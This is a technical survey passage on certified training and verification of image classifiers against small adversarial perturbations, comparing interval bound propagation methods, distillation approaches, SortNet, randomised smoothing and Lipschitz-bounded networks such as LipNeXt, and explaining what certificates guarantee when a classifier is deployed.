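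Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make the search harder. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. Their example is a single unit, relu(x + w) + 1, with input x between −1 and 1 and trainable weight w. For any w from −1 to 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN sets the lower line for the ReLU by a fixed rule that switches at w = 0, so its lower bound is 1 when w is zero or less, but equals w when w is above zero. At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01, and following the gradient slowly increases w, although reducing w by 0.01 would immediately raise the bound to 1. IBP gives the correct bound of 1 for every w from −1 to 1.

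The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move in a straight line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear. The CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree could be as high as 18 million for a network with four weighted layers of 100 units each. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck, which would explain why DeepZ does badly even though its bound is continuous.

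Tightness still matters when the other properties stay the same. When the team loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 80.0% with 1 and 13.4% with 5. They also tried to fix the flaws in the tighter bounds, but removing one tended to create another, and no modified version beat IBP.

A comparison of five bounds cannot separate these causes cleanly. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested them more directly by keeping the bounds and changing the search. They averaged the loss over many small random changes to the weights, which removes its jumps and makes its local optima shallower. With ordinary training, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% and CROWN reached 90.04%. With the faster of two smoothing methods,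 CROWN rose to 91.88% and IBP fell to 90.46%.

This reversal is good evidence that optimisation is the main obstacle. Smoothing did not help IBP, so it does not improve training in general. The result also counts against an earlier conjecture that tighter bounds do worse because they over-regularise the network, since smoothing would not remove a restriction that came from the bound. The amount of smoothing matters, though. In one test, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the bad local optimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

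### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence by combining it with an attack. MTL-IBP does this with a weighted sum:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × loss on the attacked picture + α × IBP loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. Suppose there is only one wrong class, an attack reduces the margin to 1, and the IBP lower bound on the margin is −9. The loss under attack is then 0.31 and the IBP loss is 9.00. With α = 0.01, the combined loss is 0.40. The true worst loss could be anywhere between 0.31 and 9.00, so the combined loss is "unsound", meaning that it may be lower than the true worst loss.

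SABR computes IBP bounds over a smaller box that lies inside the region and close to the attacked picture. For example, if a pixel with a stored value of 100 may range from 92 to 108 and the attack moves it to 108, a box with 0.7 times the full radius covers 96.8 to 108. The intervals start narrower, so they accumulate less error, but the box may miss the worst picture in the full region. De Palma used a fraction of 0.7 at radius 8/255 and only 0.01 at 2/255.

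TAPS instead divides the network into two parts. It uses IBP to bound the values halfway through, then runs an attack within those bounds on the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the damage in the first part and the attack underestimates it in the second, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS needs more computation than the other methods because it runs a separate attack for every class. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's smaller box.

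A poor training loss can lower the certified accuracy, but even an unsound loss cannot make the final proof unsound, because the verifier uses only the finished weights. Melis and colleagues discard any image that the network misclassifies or that AutoAttack breaks, then try IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound with α,β-CROWN on the rest. An image that remains undecided after 1,000 seconds counts as uncertified.

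This division of labour also explains why α can be so small. Training with IBP alone has to produce a network that IBP can certify. If branch and bound does the final check, the network only needs to be simple enough for this stronger method. The check can take much longer than training. Melis and colleagues needed about three days on part of a graphics processor to certify one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, compared with about seven hours to train it.

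### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, so two recent methods use them as teachers in distillation, where a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal values of a teacher whose weights stay fixed. In these methods, the teacher and student have the same design.

De Palma's method, CC-DIST, compares the student's and teacher's features, the values just before the last layer. It blends the student's features for the attacked picture with their IBP bounds, then penalises the distance between this blend and the teacher's features for the unaltered picture. It adds this penalty to a loss called CC-IBP, which resembles MTL-IBP but averages the margins instead of the losses. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the penalty raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy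 from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was within the uncertainty.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's class probabilities:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) × [ the divergence between p_teacher(x) and p_student(x′) ] + α × IBP loss

Here x is the unaltered picture, x′ is the picture after an attack on the student, and the divergence is the one used in TRADES. The student learns to give the attacked picture the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "dog", the best margin for the student is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

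Robustness transfers from teacher to student only if the student trains on attacked pictures. At 8/255, a student that copied its teacher's probabilities without the IBP term had 41.64% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with attacked pictures, but 0.52% when trained only on unaltered ones. The teacher had 42.48%. The teacher's own robustness matters less. Replacing it with an ordinarily trained teacher lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy by about half a percentage point.

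The right α depends on the radius. AD-CERT uses 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but 0.5 at 8/255, where the intervals are wider and limiting them takes a larger IBP weight. On TinyImageNet, reducing α steadily raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the IBP term became too weak.

### What the proofs cover

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both collected by Melis and colleagues. SortNet has a special architecture, and the other four methods use a seven-layer ReLU network.

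| Dataset and radius | IBP alone | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26% | 99.18 / 98.37% | – | 99.25 / 98.53% | 99.01 / 98.14% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80% | 98.74 / 93.90% | – | 98.85 / 93.98% | 98.46 / 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99% | 78.82 / 64.41% | 81.55 / 64.60% | 79.21 / 65.08% | 67.72 / 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 55.13 / 35.52% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 54.84 / 40.39% |
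| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82% | 35.97 / 27.73% | 43.78 / 27.88% | 40.06 / 28.19% | 25.69 / 18.18% |

Combining attacks with bounds helps most at small radii. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies nine points more than IBP alone and gains almost 12 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, it certifies only 0.56 points more. ReLU networks have gained little more than three points of certified accuracy at this radius since CROWN-IBP was published in 2020. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is 32.59% in a later re-run that De Palma cites.

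AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU method in every row, but its lead over CC-DIST is less than half a point. When both methods used the same teacher and software, the lead at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points, because CC-DIST reached only 59.80%. De Palma's own CC-DIST network reached 64.60%, so most of this gap probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

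Evaluation practices in this field also make small leads hard to trust. De Palma chose settings on the evaluation images, as earlier studies had done, which tends to favour whichever method received the most tuning. The certificates remain valid, but the same network may do slightly worse on new images. Results also vary randomly between runs. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) addresses fair comparison and draws on multi-objective tuning, which suits methods that trade one kind of accuracy for another.

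Proofs succeed for far fewer images as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255, CC-DIST reached 28.17% clean accuracy and 13.96% certified accuracy, compared with 6.13% certified accuracy for IBP alone. Verification on this dataset took roughly 12 days.

### SortNet and distance networks

SortNet's 40.39% is the highest certified accuracy in the table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than four points above AD-CERT. It builds on L-infinity distance networks, which replace the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

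output = the largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ| over all inputs i, plus a constant

If no input to a distance unit changes by more than ε, no difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by more than ε, so the unit's output can't either. The same holds for every later layer. By contrast, a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.01 can shift by almost 31 times ε.

An allowed change can lower the true class's score by at most ε and raise another class's score by at most ε, so the label cannot change if the margin on the unaltered picture is greater than 2ε. At radius 8/255, a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063, is enough to certify the picture without branch and bound.

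Only the largest difference determines each unit's output, so the gradient reaches just one of the unit's inputs, which makes these networks hard to train. SortNet reduces this problem by sorting the differences by size and taking a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Several inputs then contribute to the output, which still cannot change by more than ε.

The built-in limit seems to help most at large radii, where the intervals in an ordinary network become very wide. At smaller radii it does more harm than good. SortNet trails AD-CERT by about eight points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and ten points on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and notes that more generated images can improve SortNet's result further.

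### Where the accuracy is lost

At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by less than a point, because it is already so close to the accuracy under attack. Most of the lost accuracy comes from training. The adversarially trained teacher, which has the same design, has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under attack. The student, which is trained to be certifiable, has almost 20 points lower clean accuracy and 5.3 points lower accuracy under attack.

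At 2/255 the loss is more evenly divided. The student's accuracy under attack is four points lower than its teacher's, and the verifier fails to settle another 3.3 points, which better verifiers could still reduce. On MNIST at 0.3, making the classifier certifiable appears to reduce accuracy very little. The student's certified accuracy, 93.98%, is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, 93.83%.

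The leading adversarially trained classifier correctly classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255, about 38 points more than AD-CERT can certify. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only about six points below its teacher's accuracy under attack, and the other 32 points are the gap between the teacher and the leading classifier. The leading classifier is far larger and learned from 300 million generated images, whereas AD-CERT used only the original 50,000.

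The need for provability may still account for part of those 32 points, if certified training cannot use the same resources. Jovanović and colleagues report that larger networks improve certified training results only marginally. More data looks more promising. Brau and colleagues report that generated images raise certified accuracy by up to eight points for networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity. They also cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about five points, though they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

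### What interval analysis can certify

Whether IBP itself limits certified accuracy depends on how loose its bounds have to be. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this with a ratio:

propagation tightness = width of the exact output range / width of the range from IBP

A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are almost useless. In the two-pixel example, the true margin ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. IBP gives −0.1 to 0.7 for the first network, a tightness of 0.25, and 0.1 to 0.5 for the second, a tightness of 0.5. According to Melis and colleagues, the 2023 study showed that IBP-based training increases this ratio and that other training methods do not. This helps explain the paradox of tighter bounds, because training with IBP changes the network so that IBP's loose bounds become tighter.

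The adaptation restricts what the network can compute. For example, IBP is exact if, for each pixel, every path to the margin pushes the margin in the same direction, because a single corner of the region is then the worst case for every unit. But in such a network, brightening a pixel can never raise the margin in one picture and lower it in another. A useful classifier needs to allow both, since a bright pixel may belong to the cat in one photograph and to the background in another. The trained network therefore has to be a compromise between this extreme and a network that IBP cannot analyse.

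Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and others that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So if any continuous classifier can keep the right label throughout the regions around a set of images, with some margin, a ReLU network can too, and IBP can prove it. The theorem does not limit how large that network must be or show how to train it. De Palma cites later work finding that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more. The low certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore not a mathematical limit of interval analysis, but it may be a practical limit for networks of today's size and for the weights that gradient descent can find.

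## Certifying larger models with random noise or bounded sensitivity

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound the effect of a change layer by layer, and in large networks these bounds usually become too loose or take too long to compute. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks can certify classifiers of full-size ImageNet photographs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change as the picture changes. Both methods usually give their guarantee in the L2 norm, the straight-line size of a change, and the same guarantee covers only a much smaller change in the L-infinity norm.

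### A vote among noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any trained classifier, which they call the base classifier. They make many noisy copies of a picture by adding to each pixel value a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. This procedure is the "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the base classifier.

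Certifying one picture takes three steps:

1. The program labels 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. It labels 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for the candidate. From this count it computes p, a lower bound on the share of votes that the candidate would get from an unlimited number of copies. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If p is above one half, the program certifies the candidate within an L2 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

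Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is about 0.989, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57. If only 50,300 copies get the label "cat", the bound is about 0.498, which is below 0.5, so the program abstains even though most copies were labeled "cat".

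The formula depends on how quickly a label can lose votes as the picture changes and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Of the base classifiers that give "cat" a share p of the votes, the one that loses them fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For that classifier, a change of L2 size r reduces the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The share reaches one half when r is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least as many votes, so the proof works for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot justify a larger L2 radius.

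Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies agree, cutting that limit to 0.0001% reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, without any extra copies. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that the chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. They also argue that a lower error rate would require far more copies, which is overstated given this calculation.

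A more serious limitation is that the base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 size of about 14, many times larger than any change the vote can certify. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this, so Cohen and colleagues added noise of the same strength to the training images. Increasing σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture.

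### The cost in forward passes

Certifying one image takes 100,100 forward passes, one for each noisy copy. On one GPU, this took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and they certified only 500 ImageNet images. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving a picture to just inside its certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied. The correct label would still win a vote over unlimited copies, but the program will often abstain.

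Recent work tries to avoid most of the forward passes. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its predictions once on separate pictures. This calibration normally gives a guarantee on average over similar pictures, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each picture.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the original picture through the network once. They treat most of the network as linear near that picture to approximate how noise would affect the scores, then sample from that approximation. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

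This method's confidence bound accounts for the limited number of samples, but not for any error in approximating the real vote. That error could be large, because a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes and the noise is not small. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but a count of real votes is stronger evidence unless a proof also limits the approximation error.

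### Cleaning or discarding the copies

A denoiser can remove the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no training on noisy pictures. Diffusion models suit this role because they learn to recover pictures from noise. For each vote, the program adds fresh noise to the picture, the diffusion model estimates the original picture, and an ordinary classifier labels that estimate. Hu and colleagues credit diffusion methods, including the one in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), with improving on earlier smoothing results.

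The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the proof stays the same. Diffusion purification also adds noise and removes it, but it does not by itself provide a certificate, because the certificate comes from counting votes over many independent draws of noise. The drawback is that all 100,000 copies must also pass through the diffusion model.

Discarding some of the copies, by contrast, can invalidate the proof. For example, a program might discard the copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify too large a radius. If the program discards 90% of the copies and "cat" wins 90% of the remaining votes, "cat" has only 9% of all the copies. The proof needs the share of all copies because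 changing the picture can change the fraction discarded.

In their one-dimensional example, with σ = 1, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. The remedy is to include the discarded copies in the total and use both leading labels:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(winner's share of all copies) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up's share of all copies))

In the example, the shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.10. The error also occurs in practice. Khilji and colleagues found that labels changed inside radii computed the wrong way for AuditVotes, a confidence filter released by its developers.

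### What an L2 radius covers in L-infinity

An attacker with an L-infinity limit of ε can change all n pixel values by ε at once. The L2 size of that change is ε × √n, the largest possible within the limit. An L2 certificate therefore covers the whole perturbation region only up to

L-infinity radius = L2 radius / √n

For CIFAR-10, √n is 55.4, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255. For ImageNet at the common resolution, √n is 388, so an L2 radius of 1 covers 0.66/255. That is less than one brightness level, so the L-infinity region contains no other picture that an ordinary image file could store. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an L2 radius of about 1.74, and covering 4/255 on ImageNet takes about 6.1.

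An L2 certificate is still useful despite its small converted radius. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an L2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 80 levels in each of ten pixels, or 8 levels in each of a thousand. The certificate is weak only against changes spread over the whole picture, which an L-infinity attacker prefers.

The next table gives their ImageNet results with the radii converted.

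| L2 radius | L-infinity radius | σ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Even in the last row, the L-infinity radius is only half of the customary 4/255.

The number of copies also limits the radius, however good the base classifier is. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on its share is

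p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993

and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81. With σ = 0.25, the largest L2 radius the program can certify is therefore 0.95, or about 4.4/255 in L-infinity on CIFAR-10. Reaching 8/255 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label.

The alternative is to add more noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of at least 0.46 if the vote is unanimous, and about 0.75 if the lower bound on the top class's probability is 99%. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet requires a σ of about 1.6 even with a unanimous vote, which is larger than the full range of pixel values from black to full brightness.

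### Whether other noise would do better

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other types of noise might work as well for other norms as Gaussian noise does for L2. Two papers from 2020 gave reasons to doubt this for L-infinity.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) considered every possible noise distribution and required the certificate to hold for every base classifier whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. This is possible only if shifting the noise by any allowed change barely alters its distribution, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its votes.

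The allowed L-infinity changes include many that move a large number of pixels by ε and point at right angles to one another. Each has a large L2 size, so the noise has to spread widely in all of these directions. Adding them up gives

average variance of the noise per pixel value ≥ ε² × n × (1 − δ) / (800 × δ²)

The required variance grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, n. Blum and colleagues also show that this growth applies to 99% of the pixel values, so the noise can't be concentrated in a few of them. They conclude that adding normal noise and dividing the L2 radius by √n is almost the best that smoothing allows.

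This result shows how the noise must grow as images get larger, but it is much less informative about small images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with δ = 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of only about 0.09, whereas normal noise needs about 2.6. Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the true minimum may be much higher than 0.09. Still, their formula does not rule out noise that works considerably better than normal noise on images of this size.

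*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a tighter limit, but only for noise drawn independently for every pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. A sum of thousands of independent random numbers is close to normally distributed, whatever distribution each number comes from, so all such noise affects this classifier much as normal noise would.

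If the winning label has 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, the limit on the L-infinity radius is 7.07σ/√n, compared with the 2.33σ/√n that normal noise achieves. Another distribution with the same σ could therefore at most triple the radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, that would raise it from 2.7/255 to 8.1/255, just above the customary 8/255, but no known noise distribution guarantees a radius that large.

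Some plausible noise distributions are far worse than Gaussian noise. If the noise added to each pixel value is equally likely to be anything between −b and b, the certified L-infinity radius is always below 2b/n, where n is the number of pixel values in the image. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, would need b to exceed 48, while the pixel values themselves range only from 0 to 1.

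Both papers assume that the certificate uses only the vote and must hold for every base classifier. A method that also used a particular network's weights could avoid these limits, but it would lose smoothing's main advantage, which is that it works with any kind of network.

Blum and colleagues argue that the required noise hides the useful information once a picture has enough pixels. Their argument is less convincing when the extra pixels come from higher resolution, because Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of a picture tolerate more noise. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16. Averaging those 16 reduces the noise to a quarter, so the larger picture can tolerate four times as much. But the L-infinity radius is found by dividing by √n, which is also four times larger, so higher resolution need not shrink that radius but doesn't enlarge it.

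Smoothing is difficult in practice even at small radii. Blum and colleagues trained a network for smoothing on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.435. They used noise with σ = 0.12, so the lower bound on the winning share had to be at least 99.985%. Their certified accuracy was the best reported at that radius at the time, but they doubted that smoothing could reach 70%. The faster method of Lin and colleagues also gives its guarantee in L2, so its radii must also be divided by √n.

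### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Lipschitz-bounded networks need neither noise nor a vote. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A picture change of L2 size r can then move the list of scores by at most L × r. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises equally, and it can shrink by at most √2 × L × r. The label therefore can't change within

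L2 radius = margin / (√2 × L)

For a cat picture with a margin of 2 and a network with L = 1, the radius is 1.41, or about 6.5/255 in L-infinity on CIFAR-10. The calculation takes one forward pass and has no sampling error. SortNet uses the same idea but measures changes in L-infinity directly, so its radii need no conversion. Its formula has 2 in place of √2.

Finding a small L that is certain to be valid is hard. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but usually a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can double the size of a change, the product is about a million. The real effect may be far smaller, because the change one layer stretches most may be one the next layer barely stretches.

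Most designs avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices are a good way to do so because they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, which preserves the differences that the classifier needs. Scaling down the weights would also achieve a constant of 1, but most differences between pictures would then shrink at every layer, leaving very small margins.

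### LipNeXt

According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had no more than 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Their design, LipNeXt, has up to two billion weights.

Ordinary training steps would make the matrices lose their orthogonality, and earlier designs needed a lot of computation to preserve it. LipNeXt turns each training step into a small rotation and multiplies the matrix by it. Computing the rotation exactly would take too long, so LipNeXt uses the first few terms of a series, which is accurate when the step is small. Tiny errors still build up, so after every epoch LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

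The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, with equal numbers moving in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Removing these shifts reduced the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 version from 85.0% to 62.2%.

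LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers in each layer instead of using ReLUs. The absolute values of two numbers are never further apart than the numbers themselves, so this step also has a constant of 1.

Papers on these networks often give radii as 36/255 or 108/255, which look like L-infinity radii but are L2. The table shows the best LipNeXt results with the radii converted. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights and was also trained on generated images. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, each with two billion weights.

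| Dataset | L2 radius | L-infinity radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 1.30/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity radius of nearly 2/255. AD-CERT, which trains for L-infinity proofs, certifies 65.08% at 2/255 with a far smaller network and no generated images, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 79.21% against 92.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipNeXt, because converting its L2 result gives only a lower bound, and a direct L-infinity analysis of the same network might certify more. LipNeXt's largest L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.42, about a quarter of what the customary L-infinity radius of 8/255 requires, so its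 results don't establish any certified accuracy at 8/255.

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 22.4% is about eight points above the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network but well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019. The smoothing figure comes from a sample of 500 images, but sampling error is too small to explain a gap of almost 15 points. LipNeXt's advantages are that its certificate is deterministic and needs one forward pass instead of 100,100.

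Larger models and more training data both help. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by about one point at each radius. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data for a 256-million-weight version raised certified accuracy at the largest radius from 43.3% to 54.9%.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of features, to avoid training a special network from scratch. It assumes that each class's features form a roughly ellipsoidal cloud. A picture gets the label of the cloud that fits it best, and a formula gives the distance its features can move before the label changes. A limit on the encoder's sensitivity near the picture then converts this distance into an L2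 radius in pixels.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds other methods. Their approach relies on a valid upper limit on the encoder's sensitivity. Cohen and colleagues describe the exact local Lipschitz constant of a general network as intractable to compute. A looser limit is still valid, but it shrinks the certified radius in proportion.

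## Judging what the result promises in use

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images whose true labels they know. In use, a classifier receives unlabeled images that someone may already have altered. So the same kind of proof supports different conclusions in the two settings.

### A certificate for a test image

Suppose a CIFAR-10 test image shows a cat. The classifier labels it "cat", and a verifier proves that every picture within 8/255 of it gets the same label. The dataset's true label confirms that "cat" is correct, so the image counts towards certified accuracy. For Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network, 3,584 of the 10,000 test images (35.84%) met both conditions.

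In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues worked out what certified accuracy implies for images outside the test set. They assume that new images come from the same source as the test images and that the true label stays the same everywhere within the radius around each image. The classifier's average accuracy on new images is then at least its certified accuracy on images from that source, however an attacker changes them within the radius.

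The test set gives only an estimate of that certified accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error. With 95% confidence,

certified share of all such images ≥ measured share − √(ln(20) / (2 × number of test images))

For 10,000 images the correction is 1.2 points, so AD-CERT's guarantee for new images is about 34.6%. For the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, the correction is 5.5 points, which lowers their certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from 37% to 31.5%. The formula assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the training settings, but some studies of certified training did use them this way. The formula also works for empirical robust accuracy, but the resulting bound covers only the attacks the testers ran.

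The guarantee is an average. We can expect about 35 of every 100 new pictures to keep the right label under any allowed change, but the average doesn't show which ones.

### A certificate for a received image

To find out whether the guarantee holds for a particular picture, the system has to run the check on that picture when it arrives. Suppose the classifier labels a received picture "dog" and the check proves that every picture within 8/255 of it gets the same label. If an attacker altered the picture by at most 8/255, the original lies within that range, so the classifier would have labelled it "dog" too. Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that if the system answers only when the check succeeds, no answer it gives is the result of an allowed change.

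A certified answer can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes the original image of a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it makes the same mistake throughout the region. If the attacker changed some pixel value by 12/255, more than the certified radius, the original lies outside the region, and the certificate doesn't guarantee how the classifier labels it.

Certified mistakes are common. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) applied randomised smoothing to ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and 2,000 noisy copies per picture. The certified radii are measured in L2, and even the largest covers only about 0.5/255 in L-infinity.

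| L2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong labels among certified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 10% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Pictures certified at a larger radius are more often labelled correctly, so the radius is some evidence that a label is correct, but at a radius of 0.75 one certified label in ten is still wrong.

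An attacker can also make the check fail. An image that is certified at the full radius may lose its certificate after an attack, because the altered image lies closer to the boundary with another class. The original must be certified at twice the radius to guarantee that the system still answers. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of images correctly at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. If the attacker can change an image by up to 36/255 and the system checks for that radius, the system is certain to answer correctly on 68.6% of images. On another 13.1%, the attacker can't cause a wrong answer but may be able to force the system to abstain. Someone then has to decide what happens to those images, and human review may become the bottleneck.

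A check run during deployment also has to be fast. Branch and bound with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image is too slow for most uses, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network can be checked in one forward pass. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz methods for this reason.

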